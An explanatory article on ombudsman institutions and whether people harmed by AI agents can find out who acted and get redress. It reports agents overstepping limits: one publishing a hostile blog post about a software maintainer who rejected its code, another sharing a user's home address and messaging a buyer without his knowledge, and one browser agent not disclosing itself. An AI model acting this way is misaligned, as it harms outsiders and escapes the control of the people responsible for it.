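# Ombudsman institutions for people harmed by AI agents

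## Ombudsmen, AI agents and the people they affect

An ombudsman is an independent official who takes complaints from the public free of charge, investigates them with legal powers to obtain evidence, and recommends or orders a remedy. Public-sector ombudsmen investigate government bodies, while industry ombudsmen hear complaints from customers of private companies in one sector, such as telecoms or energy. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments, without a person approving each step. When an agent gets something wrong, the person harmed may never have used it and may have no contract with anyone who runs it. Nobody yet knows how well an ombudsman could help that person, because few ombudsmen have handled such a case.

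### From Sweden to the phone company

Charles XII of Sweden created the first office called ombudsman in 1713. He was in Turkey after almost 13 years abroad, and his administration at home had fallen into disarray, so he appointed a Supreme Ombudsman to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law. That official worked for the king. The modern office descends from one created in 1809, when a new constitution, adopted after a coup against a later king, gave the Swedish parliament its own ombudsman, independent of the executive. Parliament elected Lars Augustin Mannerheim as ombudsman in 1810.

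Mannerheim was a prosecutor, and complaints were a small part of his job. The office received only about 8,000 in its first century, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*. His successors came to admonish officials for minor offences they could have prosecuted, and advice gradually replaced punishment.

Finland copied the Swedish office in 1919, but hardly any other country did until after 1950. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsmen* (2009), a history by the office that handles complaints about Australia's federal government, attributes the later spread to a new post-war concern with rights, to welfare states that reached into daily life in ways the courts did not fully police, and to newly independent countries choosing their institutions. Stephan Hurwitz, who became Denmark's first ombudsman in 1955, also helped spread the idea by lecturing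 and by writing about the job in English. Lundvik (1980) recounts that New Zealand lawyers and politicians read a paper he had prepared for a 1959 seminar in Ceylon. The National Party put an ombudsman in its platform for the 1960 election, won, and in 1962 gave New Zealand the first such office outside Scandinavia. Britain followed in 1967.

Industry ombudsmen arrived later. In Australia, some took over work from public-sector ombudsmen, including the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which dates from 1993, and the energy and water ombudsman of New South Wales, which dates from 1998. Private companies can now account for most of the questions and complaints that ombudsmen receive. In Belgium, 28 ombudsman services received over 117,000 in a year, about 71,000 of them on consumer matters such as telecoms, banking, energy and retail, as The Brussels Times reported in *'Trapped in AI loop'*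 (2026).

### The usual features

The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) are the nearest thing to an international standard. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, counted ombudsmen in more than 140 states. Under its principles, nobody may give an ombudsman instructions, and any person or organisation may complain free of charge. The ombudsman has a legally enforceable right to see all relevant documents and databases, including confidential ones, and may open an investigation without an individual complaint (an own-initiative investigation). After investigating, the ombudsman makes recommendations, can require officials to respond to them within a set time, and reports publicly.

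Real offices depart from this. Britain in 1967 and France in 1973 made citizens send complaints through a member of parliament. New Zealand charged a small fee, which its office waived for people in hardship.

The ombudsman's own staff investigate complaints, so a complainant needs a plausible account of what went wrong but does not have to prove it. Hill, in the encyclopedia article *Ombudsmen*, stresses that the office favours neither the complainant nor the agency, partly because a small body with little authority needs the cooperation of the agencies it investigates.

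Hill also describes a central imbalance in the classical model, in which the ombudsman has wide powers to investigate but very weak powers to act on the findings. If an agency rejects a recommendation, the traditional ombudsman can only report to the legislature and hope that publicity persuades the agency to comply. The Philippine ombudsman, however, can direct officials to act, and industry ombudsmen can often make decisions that bind the company.

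### One complaint from start to finish

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman covers councils and care providers in England and publishes its decisions. In its decision *Bath and North East Somerset Council (24 019 374)* (2025), bailiffs working for the council contacted a man, "Mr X", in late November 2024 about an unpaid traffic penalty. The papers showed his name, but somebody else's address and a car he had never owned.

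Mr X had to complain to the council first. The ombudsman expects people to give the organisation a chance to respond, usually by going through every stage of its complaints procedure. Someone who gets no answer can go to the ombudsman after a reasonable time, which its guide *How to Complain* puts at up to 16 weeks in most cases. People must normally do so within 12 months of first knowing about the problem. The council told Mr X only that it had not given the bailiffs his contact details and that he should write to them.

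Two teams check each complaint that gets past this point. An intake team checks that the organisation has finished dealing with it. An assessment team then checks whether the law allows an investigation and whether the complainant has suffered a significant personal injustice, and aims to decide within 20 working days. The ombudsman closes most of the cases it receives without a full investigation. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Havant Borough Council (19 017 819)* (2021), for example, a man had received a summons for a namesake's council tax, and the ombudsman did not investigate further because the council had already offered a suitable remedy.

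The ombudsman investigated Mr X's complaint. During an investigation, investigators put written questions to the council, and they can also inspect files and interview staff. By law they have the same powers as the High Court to require documents and witnesses, though they rarely use these powers formally. If a council keeps refusing, they can issue a summons that names its chief executive. The ombudsman's *Manual for Councils* warns that anyone who ignores a summons without a lawful excuse risks contempt proceedings.

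After the ombudsman became involved, the council apologised to Mr X, confirmed that he owed nothing and promised that the bailiffs would delete his details. He then received the same penalty notice by post. An order from the traffic enforcement centre had reopened the closed case in the council's computer system, and the case now listed the address that Mr X had provided. The council called this an automated error.

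The investigator sent a draft decision to both sides for comment and issued the final one in June 2025. It upheld the complaint on three grounds: the council had refused to take responsibility for its contractor, its later apology came without payment, and its system had revived a case the council had promised was closed. The council agreed to apologise again, pay £150, show evidence of staff training and find out whether staff could catch such automatic notices before they went out. The bailiffs had made the first mistake, but all the recommendations went to the council because the ombudsman treats a contractor's actions on a council's behalf as the council's own.

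Peters (2026), in *Ombudsman to stop symbolic payouts in council complaint cases*, reports that the ombudsman will drop symbolic payments, such as the £150, for complaints lodged from the start of 2027. Redress (whatever puts a wrong right) can take other forms, and a changed practice may be worth more than the money. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Salford City Council (20 011 259)* (2021), a council had twice chased a man for tax owed by someone with the same name. Its staff instructions explained how to link a person to a debt but not how to undo the link, and the council agreed to review them.

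For most complainants, the published decision is the final report. It goes online six weeks after the parties receive it, stays there for five years, and names the council but not its officers. The ombudsman reserves a fuller public interest report, with a public announcement and press attention, for a small number of investigations, according to its *Guide for statutory officers and senior leaders*. If a council still refuses to comply after a further report, the last step is a statement of non-compliance, which the ombudsman publishes if the council does not.

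How far an ombudsman's investigation can get depends on what people wrote down or recorded. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Birmingham City Council (24 006 493)* (2024), a bailiff had collected £1,274.98 from a man for council tax he did not owe. The mistaken identity was easy to establish because the two names were spelt differently. The man also complained that the bailiff had been aggressive, but the investigator could not reach a finding on this because the body camera had been off for part of the visit and nobody had recorded the calls on the bailiff's mobile phone.

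### Courts, regulators and in-house teams

A court decides legal rights and issues binding orders, but the parties must find their own evidence. Suing also costs money, which is why the Council of Europe's *25 "Venice Principles"* presents the free ombudsman as open to people who could not afford to sue. An ombudsman instead examines whether there was maladministration, which means faulty conduct such as delay, unfairness or ignoring one's own rules, whether or not it was illegal. An ombudsman is not an appeal body. Coventry City Council's *Contacting the Ombudsman* tells residents that the ombudsman can check whether a council took the right steps in reaching a decision but cannot review the decision itself.

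Regulators enforce rules across everyone they supervise, but they are often not responsible for putting things right for one complainant. In the Bath decision, for example, Mr X could have gone to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which can take enforcement action over misused personal data. The investigator took the case anyway, because the regulator does not recommend payments for distress and has no authority over how bailiffs collect penalties.

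An in-house complaints team works for the organisation that the complaint is about, and this can be true even of someone with the title of ombudsman. Many American companies and agencies employ ombudsmen who report to the head of the organisation or only mediate, and Hill calls these "quasi-ombudsmen". Companies began creating such mediators in the 1970s, largely to avoid lawsuits. They may well help the people who go to them, but management can withdraw their independence at any time.

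### What makes a system an agent

A chatbot stops after answering a prompt, while an agent keeps going, which Shi and DiFranzo (2026) treat as the defining feature of an agent in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. The agent runs in a loop, taking a step, getting the result and taking another, and the person who set the task does not approve each step. Their examples are a coding agent that edits files and runs tests, a browser agent that fills in and submits forms, and a service agent that changes a booking.

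Consumer versions are now common. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI has a line of "always on" helpers called dots. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

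AI systems also collect debts. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes an Indian collection platform with an AI call centre, where security flaws exposed 6.6 million accounts and 315,000 call recordings. These figures give an idea of the scale of such platforms, although the case was a data security failure rather than an agent pursuing the wrong person.

Four roles need separate names, because a complaint has to land on somebody:

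- The *provider* is the company that makes the AI model or agent product.
- The *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work for its own purposes.
- The *user* gives the agent its instructions.
- An *affected third party* is a person touched by the agent's action who is neither its user nor a customer of its deployer or provider.

In the keyboard sale, Meta was the provider, and Robb was both deployer and user. The buyer is a borderline case. He had not asked any agent for anything, but he had dealings with both Meta and Robb because he was buying from Robb on Meta's marketplace. Shi and DiFranzo point to people less directly involved, such as a worker whose colleague's agent edits a record they share.

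### The landlord's letter

In a hypothetical case, a landlord uses an AI agent, bought from a software company, to collect rent. When a tenant falls behind, the landlord tells the agent to recover the money. The agent searches for the tenant but finds another woman with the same name, who has no connection to the landlord or the software company, and writes to her employer about the unpaid rent. Nobody reads the letter before the agent sends it.

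The software company is the provider, and the landlord is both deployer and user. The woman is an affected third party. She is not the landlord's tenant or the software company's customer, and she has not used the software or signed anything. She first hears of the matter from her employer.

Her trouble looks much like Mr X's, including the shared name, but he had several advantages. He knew which council the bailiffs worked for, and he could complain to that council and then to an ombudsman with power over both the council and its contractor. The woman may struggle even to learn that an agent wrote the letter. A private landlord is not a government body, and an industry ombudsman serves customers, which she is not. So she may lack standing, the legal entitlement to bring a complaint, at every body that might otherwise take her case.

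There is little direct evidence on whether an ombudsman could still give her recourse, either an existing one with a wider remit or one of the new bodies proposed for AI. Ombudsmen have started to deal with AI, but neither of two examples from October 2026 concerns an agent that acted on its own against a stranger. The Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that chatbots and rigid web forms trap people until they give up on their rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) dealt with outside experts who use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funding.

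Most of the evidence therefore comes from older automated systems and from decisions that people made. It probably applies best to the middle of the complaints process, where an investigator obtains records, tests the organisation's explanation and settles on a remedy. That work is much the same whether a clerk, an older automated system or an AI agent made the error, as long as somebody kept records. The evidence applies less well to the start of the process, where the complainant has to know whom to complain about and a complaint body needs the authority to consider the case.

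## What theory predicts about complaint bodies

Most of the theory relevant to complaint bodies predates AI agents and concerns ordinary disputes or government departments. Applied to agents, it predicts that an ombudsman would hear from very few affected third parties, and that a small landlord would be less likely than a council to follow its recommendations.

### From an injury to a complaint

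*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how an injury becomes a complaint through naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means realising that an experience has harmed one. Blaming means holding another person or organisation at fault and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming means telling that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if they refuse it, offer only part of the remedy, or delay in a way that looks like resistance.

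For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only when workers came to see their condition as a problem, and a worker still had to hold the employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible.

Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and according to Felstiner and colleagues, most drop out at the early stages. Some people never notice the injury. Others blame themselves, or complain to friends but never to whoever was responsible. An ombudsman comes in after these stages and mostly sees people who have already made a claim without success, as Mr X had in Bath.

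In the landlord example, the woman notices the harm easily because her employer tells her about the letter. If the agent had reported the debt to a tenant-screening company instead, she might have noticed only that landlords kept turning her down. Blaming is hard in either version because she has no particular reason to think of a landlord's software. In the original example, she may take the letter for a scam or suspect somebody who dislikes her.

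Seeking redress for harm done by an AI system also involves four practical steps, though people often go back and forth between them:

1. Start the process, which requires knowing that an AI system was involved and what harm it did.
2. Choose a route, such as the company's own complaints team, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.
3. Gather evidence.
4. Receive the decision, and accept or challenge it.

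An ombudsman helps most with evidence, and it gives anyone with standing an inexpensive way to seek redress. It does much less for someone who can't get a complaint started. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on reports about American state governments that failed to notify people of algorithmic decisions, explained the decisions badly or gave too little information about how to appeal. In those cases, a public body had at least made a decision about the person. When an AI agent makes a mistake about a stranger, there may be no decision about her that anyone would think to tell her about.

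### How many complaints to expect

Kritzer, who studies litigation, describes a lawsuit as developing through a series of stages, with a barrier to cross at each. Complaints to an ombudsman can be put into a simple formula on the same lines:

Expected complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share who can identify a responsible party × share who know of the body and may use it × share who complain

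Each share applies only to the people who got past the previous barrier. The numbers below are invented to show how the multiplication works. Surveys of awareness and complaint rates may provide real values for the last two shares.

| | Customers | Affected third parties |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who notice | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share who can identify a responsible party | 0.4 | 0.05 |
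| Share who know of the body and may use it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share who complain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected complaints | 60 | 3 |

The last two shares are the same in both columns, so the twentyfold gap comes entirely from noticing the harm and identifying who did it. The 0.3 is probably too high for third parties. If a body accepts complaints only from customers, that share is zero for third parties, and so is their total.

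Three complaints may be too few to reveal a pattern. Suppose an office opens a systemic investigation, which examines a fault that affects many people, once it has five similar complaints. If people complain independently of one another and each is unlikely to do so, the number of complaints roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* complaints is then e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where *m* is the expected number. The chance of five or more is about 18% when *m* = 3 and nearly 100% when *m* = 60.

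The office would still have a 95% chance of receiving at least one complaint from the third parties. So it would probably learn of the problem but would usually have no reason to think it was widespread, even though the agent had harmed 10,000 people.

Real complaints are not independent. Felstiner and colleagues mention a Chicago television programme about a woman who won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women phoned the television station with similar stories. Such clustering makes both no complaints and very many complaints more likely than the Poisson calculation implies. Staff may also fail to connect five complaints about five different landlords unless somebody records that all five landlords used the same agent.

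The next table changes one share at a time for the third parties and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Expected complaints | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 18% |
| Share who know of the body and may use it doubles to 0.6 | 6 | 71% |
| Share who complain doubles to 0.2 | 6 | 71% |
| Share who notice rises to the customers' 0.5 | 7.5 | 87% |
| Share who can identify a responsible party rises to the customers' 0.4 | 24 | over 99.9% |

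An ombudsman can do something about the second and third rows by advertising, simplifying its forms, taking complaints by phone and helping people write them. It usually cannot decide who may complain, because the legislature or the scheme's rules determine that. It also can do little to make strangers notice an agent's mistake. That would take a rule that deployers must notify the people their agents act on, or that an agent must identify itself and whoever it acts for.

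In the invented example, only 100 of the 10,000 third parties both notice the harm and can identify somebody responsible. Even an ombudsman that everybody knew, trusted and used could therefore receive at most 100 complaints. It might receive more if it accepted complaints against unknown parties and used its legal powers to trace the agent, but the law would have to allow this and somebody must have kept the records.

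### Fire alarms and police patrols

Few people complain, but relying on complaints has a classic defence in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress controls government agencies. Overseers can monitor agencies themselves, which is "police patrol" oversight, or wait for affected people and interest groups to report trouble, which is "fire alarm" oversight. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) summarises the argument as being that Congress may look idle and still be in control, because the prospect of an alarm deters some misbehaviour.

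Alarms also save the overseer work. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that direct monitoring takes time and effort that could go elsewhere, and that it defeats much of the purpose of delegating work to specialists. An agent can take many small actions, most of them harmless, so inspecting them all would take a lot of time. A complaint directs the overseer to an action that somebody thinks went wrong.

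The drawback in their model is that an informant may lie. A legislator who cannot check a report has to judge the person making it, and Bawn lists three grounds on which a report may be credible: the informant went to some expense, would suffer for lying, or is known to want the same thing as the legislator. An ombudsman deliberately removes the first ground by making complaints free, and can do without it because its own staff check the complainant's account. This checking is probably the best theoretical argument for an ombudsman over a simple hotline for reporting AI incidents.

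A low number of complaints is harder to interpret, because it may mean that deterrence is working or that nobody noticed the harm. With the invented shares above, we would expect three complaints from 10,000 third parties and also from just 500 customers. An office that ranked problems by the number of complaints would treat these as equally serious. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn, 1998) makes a similar but more general argument about fire alarms: regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent if the information reaching their political overseers is too coarse for the complexity of what is being regulated.

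Critics also object that complaint-driven oversight favours people who are articulate, confident and well connected. The theory supports this objection. In the model Bawn discusses, an organised interest group has the expertise to understand what an agency is doing, while an unorganised one has to spend effort to find out. Strangers harmed by the same AI agent are about as unorganised as a group can be, and most of them do not know the others exist. Experience also matters. Felstiner and colleagues cite a prepaid legal services plan whose new members were more likely to use it if they had consulted a lawyer before.

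They suspect that making the final stage of a dispute easier can even increase inequality, because it helps only people who got through the earlier stages. With the invented numbers, if an ombudsman doubles the share of eligible people who complain, customers send 60 more complaints and third parties send three more. The ratio between the groups stays at twenty to one, but most of the extra work goes to the group that was already better served.

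Defenders of ombudsmen reply that own-initiative powers let the office carry out a police patrol where it suspects that people are being harmed but not complaining. This could work rather well for AI agents, since the records may reveal people who don't know that anything happened. Felstiner and colleagues note that a researcher could find house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the loan documents, without asking the buyers whether they felt wronged. An investigator could do something similar with an agent's action log, which records what the agent did, when, with which permissions and on whose instruction. By comparing the people the agent wrote about with the landlords' tenants, the investigator would find the woman in the example and anyone else in her position.

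The reply is only partly convincing. Patrols cost an ombudsman money, as they do Congress, and the office has to decide where to look. If it takes its leads from complaints and newspapers, much of the original bias comes back. One cheap correction would be to search the logs after a single credible complaint from a third party. In the invented example, this would trigger a search 95% of the time, compared with 18% under the rule of five.

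### Why anyone obeys a recommendation

Suppose the complaint does arrive and the ombudsman finds for the woman. Many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, so one can question whether they hold anyone to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

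By this definition, publishing an agent's action log would not be accountability. A forum could use the log, but it would still have to question the deployer about it and reach a judgement. An ombudsman is well equipped to do both, but in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, and scholars have argued over whether accountability requires that power. Bovens thinks the possibility of some sanction is essential, but he chose the word "consequences" partly because "sanction" would exclude ombudsmen, who can still be very effective at securing redress.

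He attributes much of their influence to what he calls the shadow of hierarchy. The ombudsman reports to parliament or a minister, parliament can press the minister, and the minister can press the head of the agency. An official who knows this may give way long before parliament takes an interest. Publicity works similarly, since having to explain oneself on television is already a consequence. It also informs other organisations, which may change their practices after reading about another's mistake.

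Repeated dealings probably also encourage cooperation. A council that rejects a recommendation this month will have other cases before the same ombudsman next month, so it has reason to want a reputation for cooperating. Bawn makes a similar point about interest groups, which have more to lose by lying to Congress if they expect to have a stake in future decisions.

None of this guarantees compliance, even from government. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that legislators occasionally have to intervene for formal controls to work, and that researchers know far less about those decisions than about the controls. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes the question of whether legislatures control agencies as unresolved after decades of research. Ombudsmen's records are better evidence about compliance than theory is.

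Most of these pressures are weaker or absent against a small private deployer. The landlord has no minister above him, and he may never deal with the ombudsman again. Publicity works only if people are paying attention, and smaller bodies tend to get less attention. Seifter (2018) finds that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely.

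The state agencies in Seifter's account still have budgets, press officers and elected politicians above them, so a landlord with three flats can expect less attention than they do. But publicity may sometimes hurt the landlord more than it hurts an agency, if his prospective tenants read the local news.

The ombudsman also has to decide whom to address. Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Forums often deal with this by holding the whole organisation responsible, as the English ombudsman does when it names a council rather than its officers. That works inside one organisation, but it does not settle whether the landlord or the software company should answer for the letter, and without a rule each can blame the other. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who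 counts establishing the facts and assigning responsibility as part of accountability itself. With AI agents, those tasks may be the larger part of the work.

The software company may be the more promising target for a recommendation. It sells to many landlords, would probably deal with the ombudsman again, and could change the agent to check a date of birth before writing to anyone's employer. That change would protect people who never complained. But the company has no minister above it either, so the ombudsman would have to rely on its concern for its reputation.

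The power to issue binding orders would help an ombudsman deal with a landlord who ignores a recommendation, but not with a deployer whom nobody can identify, because an order, like a recommendation, must be addressed to someone.

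## Evidence from AI agents in use: can a harmed outsider find out who acted?

In a well-documented case from February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a man who never learned the name of the person running it. He knew a lot about software and had help from strangers, so most people would probably have found out less. Public documents about agents give little reason to expect better results for others, since they contain much more about what agents can do than about how an outsider could challenge one.

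### An attack from an unknown owner

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Willison (2026) recounts that an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub, offered the project a small performance improvement, which Shambaugh turned down. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post it had written about him, accusing him of "gatekeeping".

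Shambaugh noticed the harm at once because the agent had shown him the link, but finding someone to hold responsible was much harder. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes appealing for the owner to come forward and, with a reader's help, assembling the account's public activity. The account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that software had written the post, but it did not identify an owner.

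The deployer, who was also the agent's user, came forward after six days but stayed anonymous. The deployer said that the agent was a social experiment, that nobody had told it to attack anyone, and that nobody had read the post before it was published. Most instructions were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running one's own agents, and the deployer switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

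Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, 20% likely that the deployer directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was only pretending to be an agent. He has no logs beyond the GitHub activity, so he cannot check the deployer's account. Others are cautious too. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent", and the incident title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) includes "allegedly".

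Shambaugh got very little redress. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online, and Shambaugh considered the deployer's apology half-hearted. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut the agent down. By then the post had done some damage. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

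A second AI error about Shambaugh ended differently. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute using quotations that an AI system had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication within days, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh says this happened because readers knew whom to blame and the publisher had a reputation to protect.

Shambaugh also calls himself "uniquely well-prepared". He had experimented with coding agents, recognised that one had written the post, and had hours free that day to reply publicly. He points out that a person without these advantages might have taken the author for an obsessive human.

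### When the responsible party is easy to find

Some outsiders can easily find someone to complain to. The buyer in the Toronto keyboard sale had the seller's home address and was messaging his account. Large companies can often do this too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that such assistants work just like human ones when they fetch content for a user. Amazon noticed the agent on its website and already knew which company made it.

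Three cases are too few to show how often outsiders find out who acted, and reported incidents are a biased sample. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports. A case is unlikely to reach either if the harmed person never realises that an agent was involved, so the databases probably overstate how easy it is to notice an agent's mistake.

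### What 63 public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, all dating from 2020 onwards. Their method follows one action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to a challenge by someone it affected. The table applies these stages to the landlord's letter and shows how many documents had the feature matching each stage clearly or partly visible.

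| Stage | Question about the landlord's letter | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who let the agent contact employers? | 17 | 38 |
| Action | Which step did the harm, and with which tool? | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What record connects the landlord's instruction to the letter? | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | Could anyone have stopped the letter before it went out? | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | Did anything independent of the agent check that it had the right woman? | 4 | 36 |
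| Recovery | Can anyone retract the letter or repair the damage? | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | Can the woman get somebody to review what happened? | 1 | 28 |

The stages help the woman only if they connect. A perfect record of the letter is no use to her if she has no reference number for it, or if nobody has to respond when she quotes one.

Shi and DiFranzo applied fairly strict rules. They did not count retrying a failed task as recovery, because a second attempt does not undo the effects of the first. They counted a feedback form as a clear route to contest an action only if the document also described a review. The only clear route came from a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, rather than from a description of a working agent. Thirty documents clearly addressed effects on third parties, but they seldom described a procedure for those people.

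These counts are weak evidence about agents in use. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and only one person did the coding. They looked only at public material, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Most of the documents are also research papers, and a paper about a coding benchmark would not normally include a complaints procedure. The other 17 documents are a fairer test, though a small one. They show a similar pattern: tool access is clear in 11, traces in nine, recovery in none and a route to contest in one.

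The audit is stronger evidence about what an outsider can find out. She cannot see a company's internal controls, so she may have only public documents to rely on.

### What developers disclose about their products

The AI Agent Index is a better guide to actual products. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved. They invited the companies to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. The data are almost a year old and predate Meta's Muse.

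For 21 of the 30 agents, the index found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Platforms for building agents generally leave this disclosure to the businesses that use them. In the landlord example, the software company could therefore leave it to the landlord, who may never have thought about it, to tell people that an agent wrote the letter.

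Websites have a somewhat better chance of recognising an agent. Developers of seven agents publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check, while six agents present themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check the signature against a published key and confirm that the request came from that product. This would barely help the woman, because only the website receives the signature, and it identifies the product rather than the landlord.

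Logs are also mostly for users. Ten agents show the user a detailed trace of their actions and six show a summary, but for many business agents it is unclear from the index whether anyone can monitor individual runs. The index has no field for complaint channels, so it doesn't show how many developers accept complaints from outsiders. Of the 30 agents, 18 have programmes for reporting security flaws, so a researcher who finds a bug may have a clearer route to the developer than a person the agent has harmed.

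Proposals for compensation can also leave out outsiders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes a standard by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that would use escrow and a form of insurance to reimburse users when an agent loses their money. As he describes it, the scheme would not compensate outsiders.

### What an investigator would need

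Suppose the woman's complaint does reach an ombudsman with the power to investigate. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. The table adapts their list to the landlord's letter and adds the deployer's identity.

| Record | What it could settle | Who might hold it |
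|---|---|---|
| Action log, including instructions | What the landlord asked for, what the agent found and whom it wrote to | Software company or landlord |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions and company policies | Whether other landlords' agents have the same fault | Software company and the model's developer |
| Permissions and accounts | Whether the landlord had let the agent write to employers, and in whose name | Software company, landlord or email service |
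| Deployer's identity | Who should answer the complaint | Software company's customer records |

With these records, an investigator could tell apart causes that look the same from outside. Ezell and colleagues distinguish faults in how developers built the system, problems in the situation where it was working, and errors in how the agent handled the task. If the software had no step for checking a date of birth, the records would point towards the software company; if the landlord had supplied only a name, they would point towards the landlord. If the agent had the right date of birth and ignored it, they would probably also point to the company, but the investigator would want to know whether this happens often.

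Many agents write out a chain of reasoning as they work. This may reveal a false assumption, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its output, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against what the agent did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends finding out which identity the agent used for each tool call, because this helps show whether somebody had set up its access badly or the agent had got around the controls.

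The bigger problem may be that logs are deleted before an ombudsman can see them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage, unless the law required it. A complainant may have to wait 16 weeks before the English local government ombudsman will look at a case, and the model company's copy of the log could be deleted in that time. The landlord or the software company may also have a copy, but only if it chose to keep one.

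Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store logs for an initial period, extend that period when necessary for an investigation, and set longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Debt collection seems to be one of these riskier uses. Extending storage once a dispute begins does not help someone who learns of the harm after the log has been deleted.

### From an agent to a person

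A log may record an agent's name without identifying anyone who can answer for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a network intrusion whose logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", followed by a build number. That name points to Anthropic as the model's maker, but it does not show that Anthropic gave the instructions. The version number also does not single out one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that two agents built from the same release can share both a version label and the digital fingerprint of their model. In the landlord example, every customer of the software company might have an agent with the same version number.

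A harmed outsider could find out who acted if each running agent had its own identifier linked to a responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes between an identifier that only shows that an agent was involved and a registration that ties the agent to a legal person and to the documents defining its authority. An ombudsman needs the registration, because the identifier alone does not show who is responsible. The paper notes that the EU's registry does not cover agents outside the law's list of high-risk uses, and most agents probably fall outside it.

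China is building a national identity layer for agents. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), the system verifies a person once, and that person then links each agent by registering its public key and accepting a digital credential. The paper also argues that people who run agents have legitimate reasons not to identify themselves to every platform and stranger they deal with. An ombudsman could work with such an arrangement if it had the right to learn the person's name when it received a complaint.

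*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a different way to trace an agent. Somebody puts a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The company hosting the model can then find the session that read the canary and the account behind it, so nobody has to register in advance. Shambaugh might have been able to use this method, since MJ Rathbun was reading replies on GitHub. The woman could use it only if the landlord's agent reads replies to its letters. Even then, the account might belong to the software company, which would have to work out which landlord was using the agent.

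### The hardest cases

Canaries work only if there is a company to search for them. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so a person can run an agent at home without any provider keeping logs or customer details. Registration would help only if that person registered. The investigator would have to turn to the services the agent used, such as an email company or a web host. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that these tool providers can keep logs, as deployers can, though the tool providers' records may reveal more about the tool's effects than about the agent's overall behaviour.

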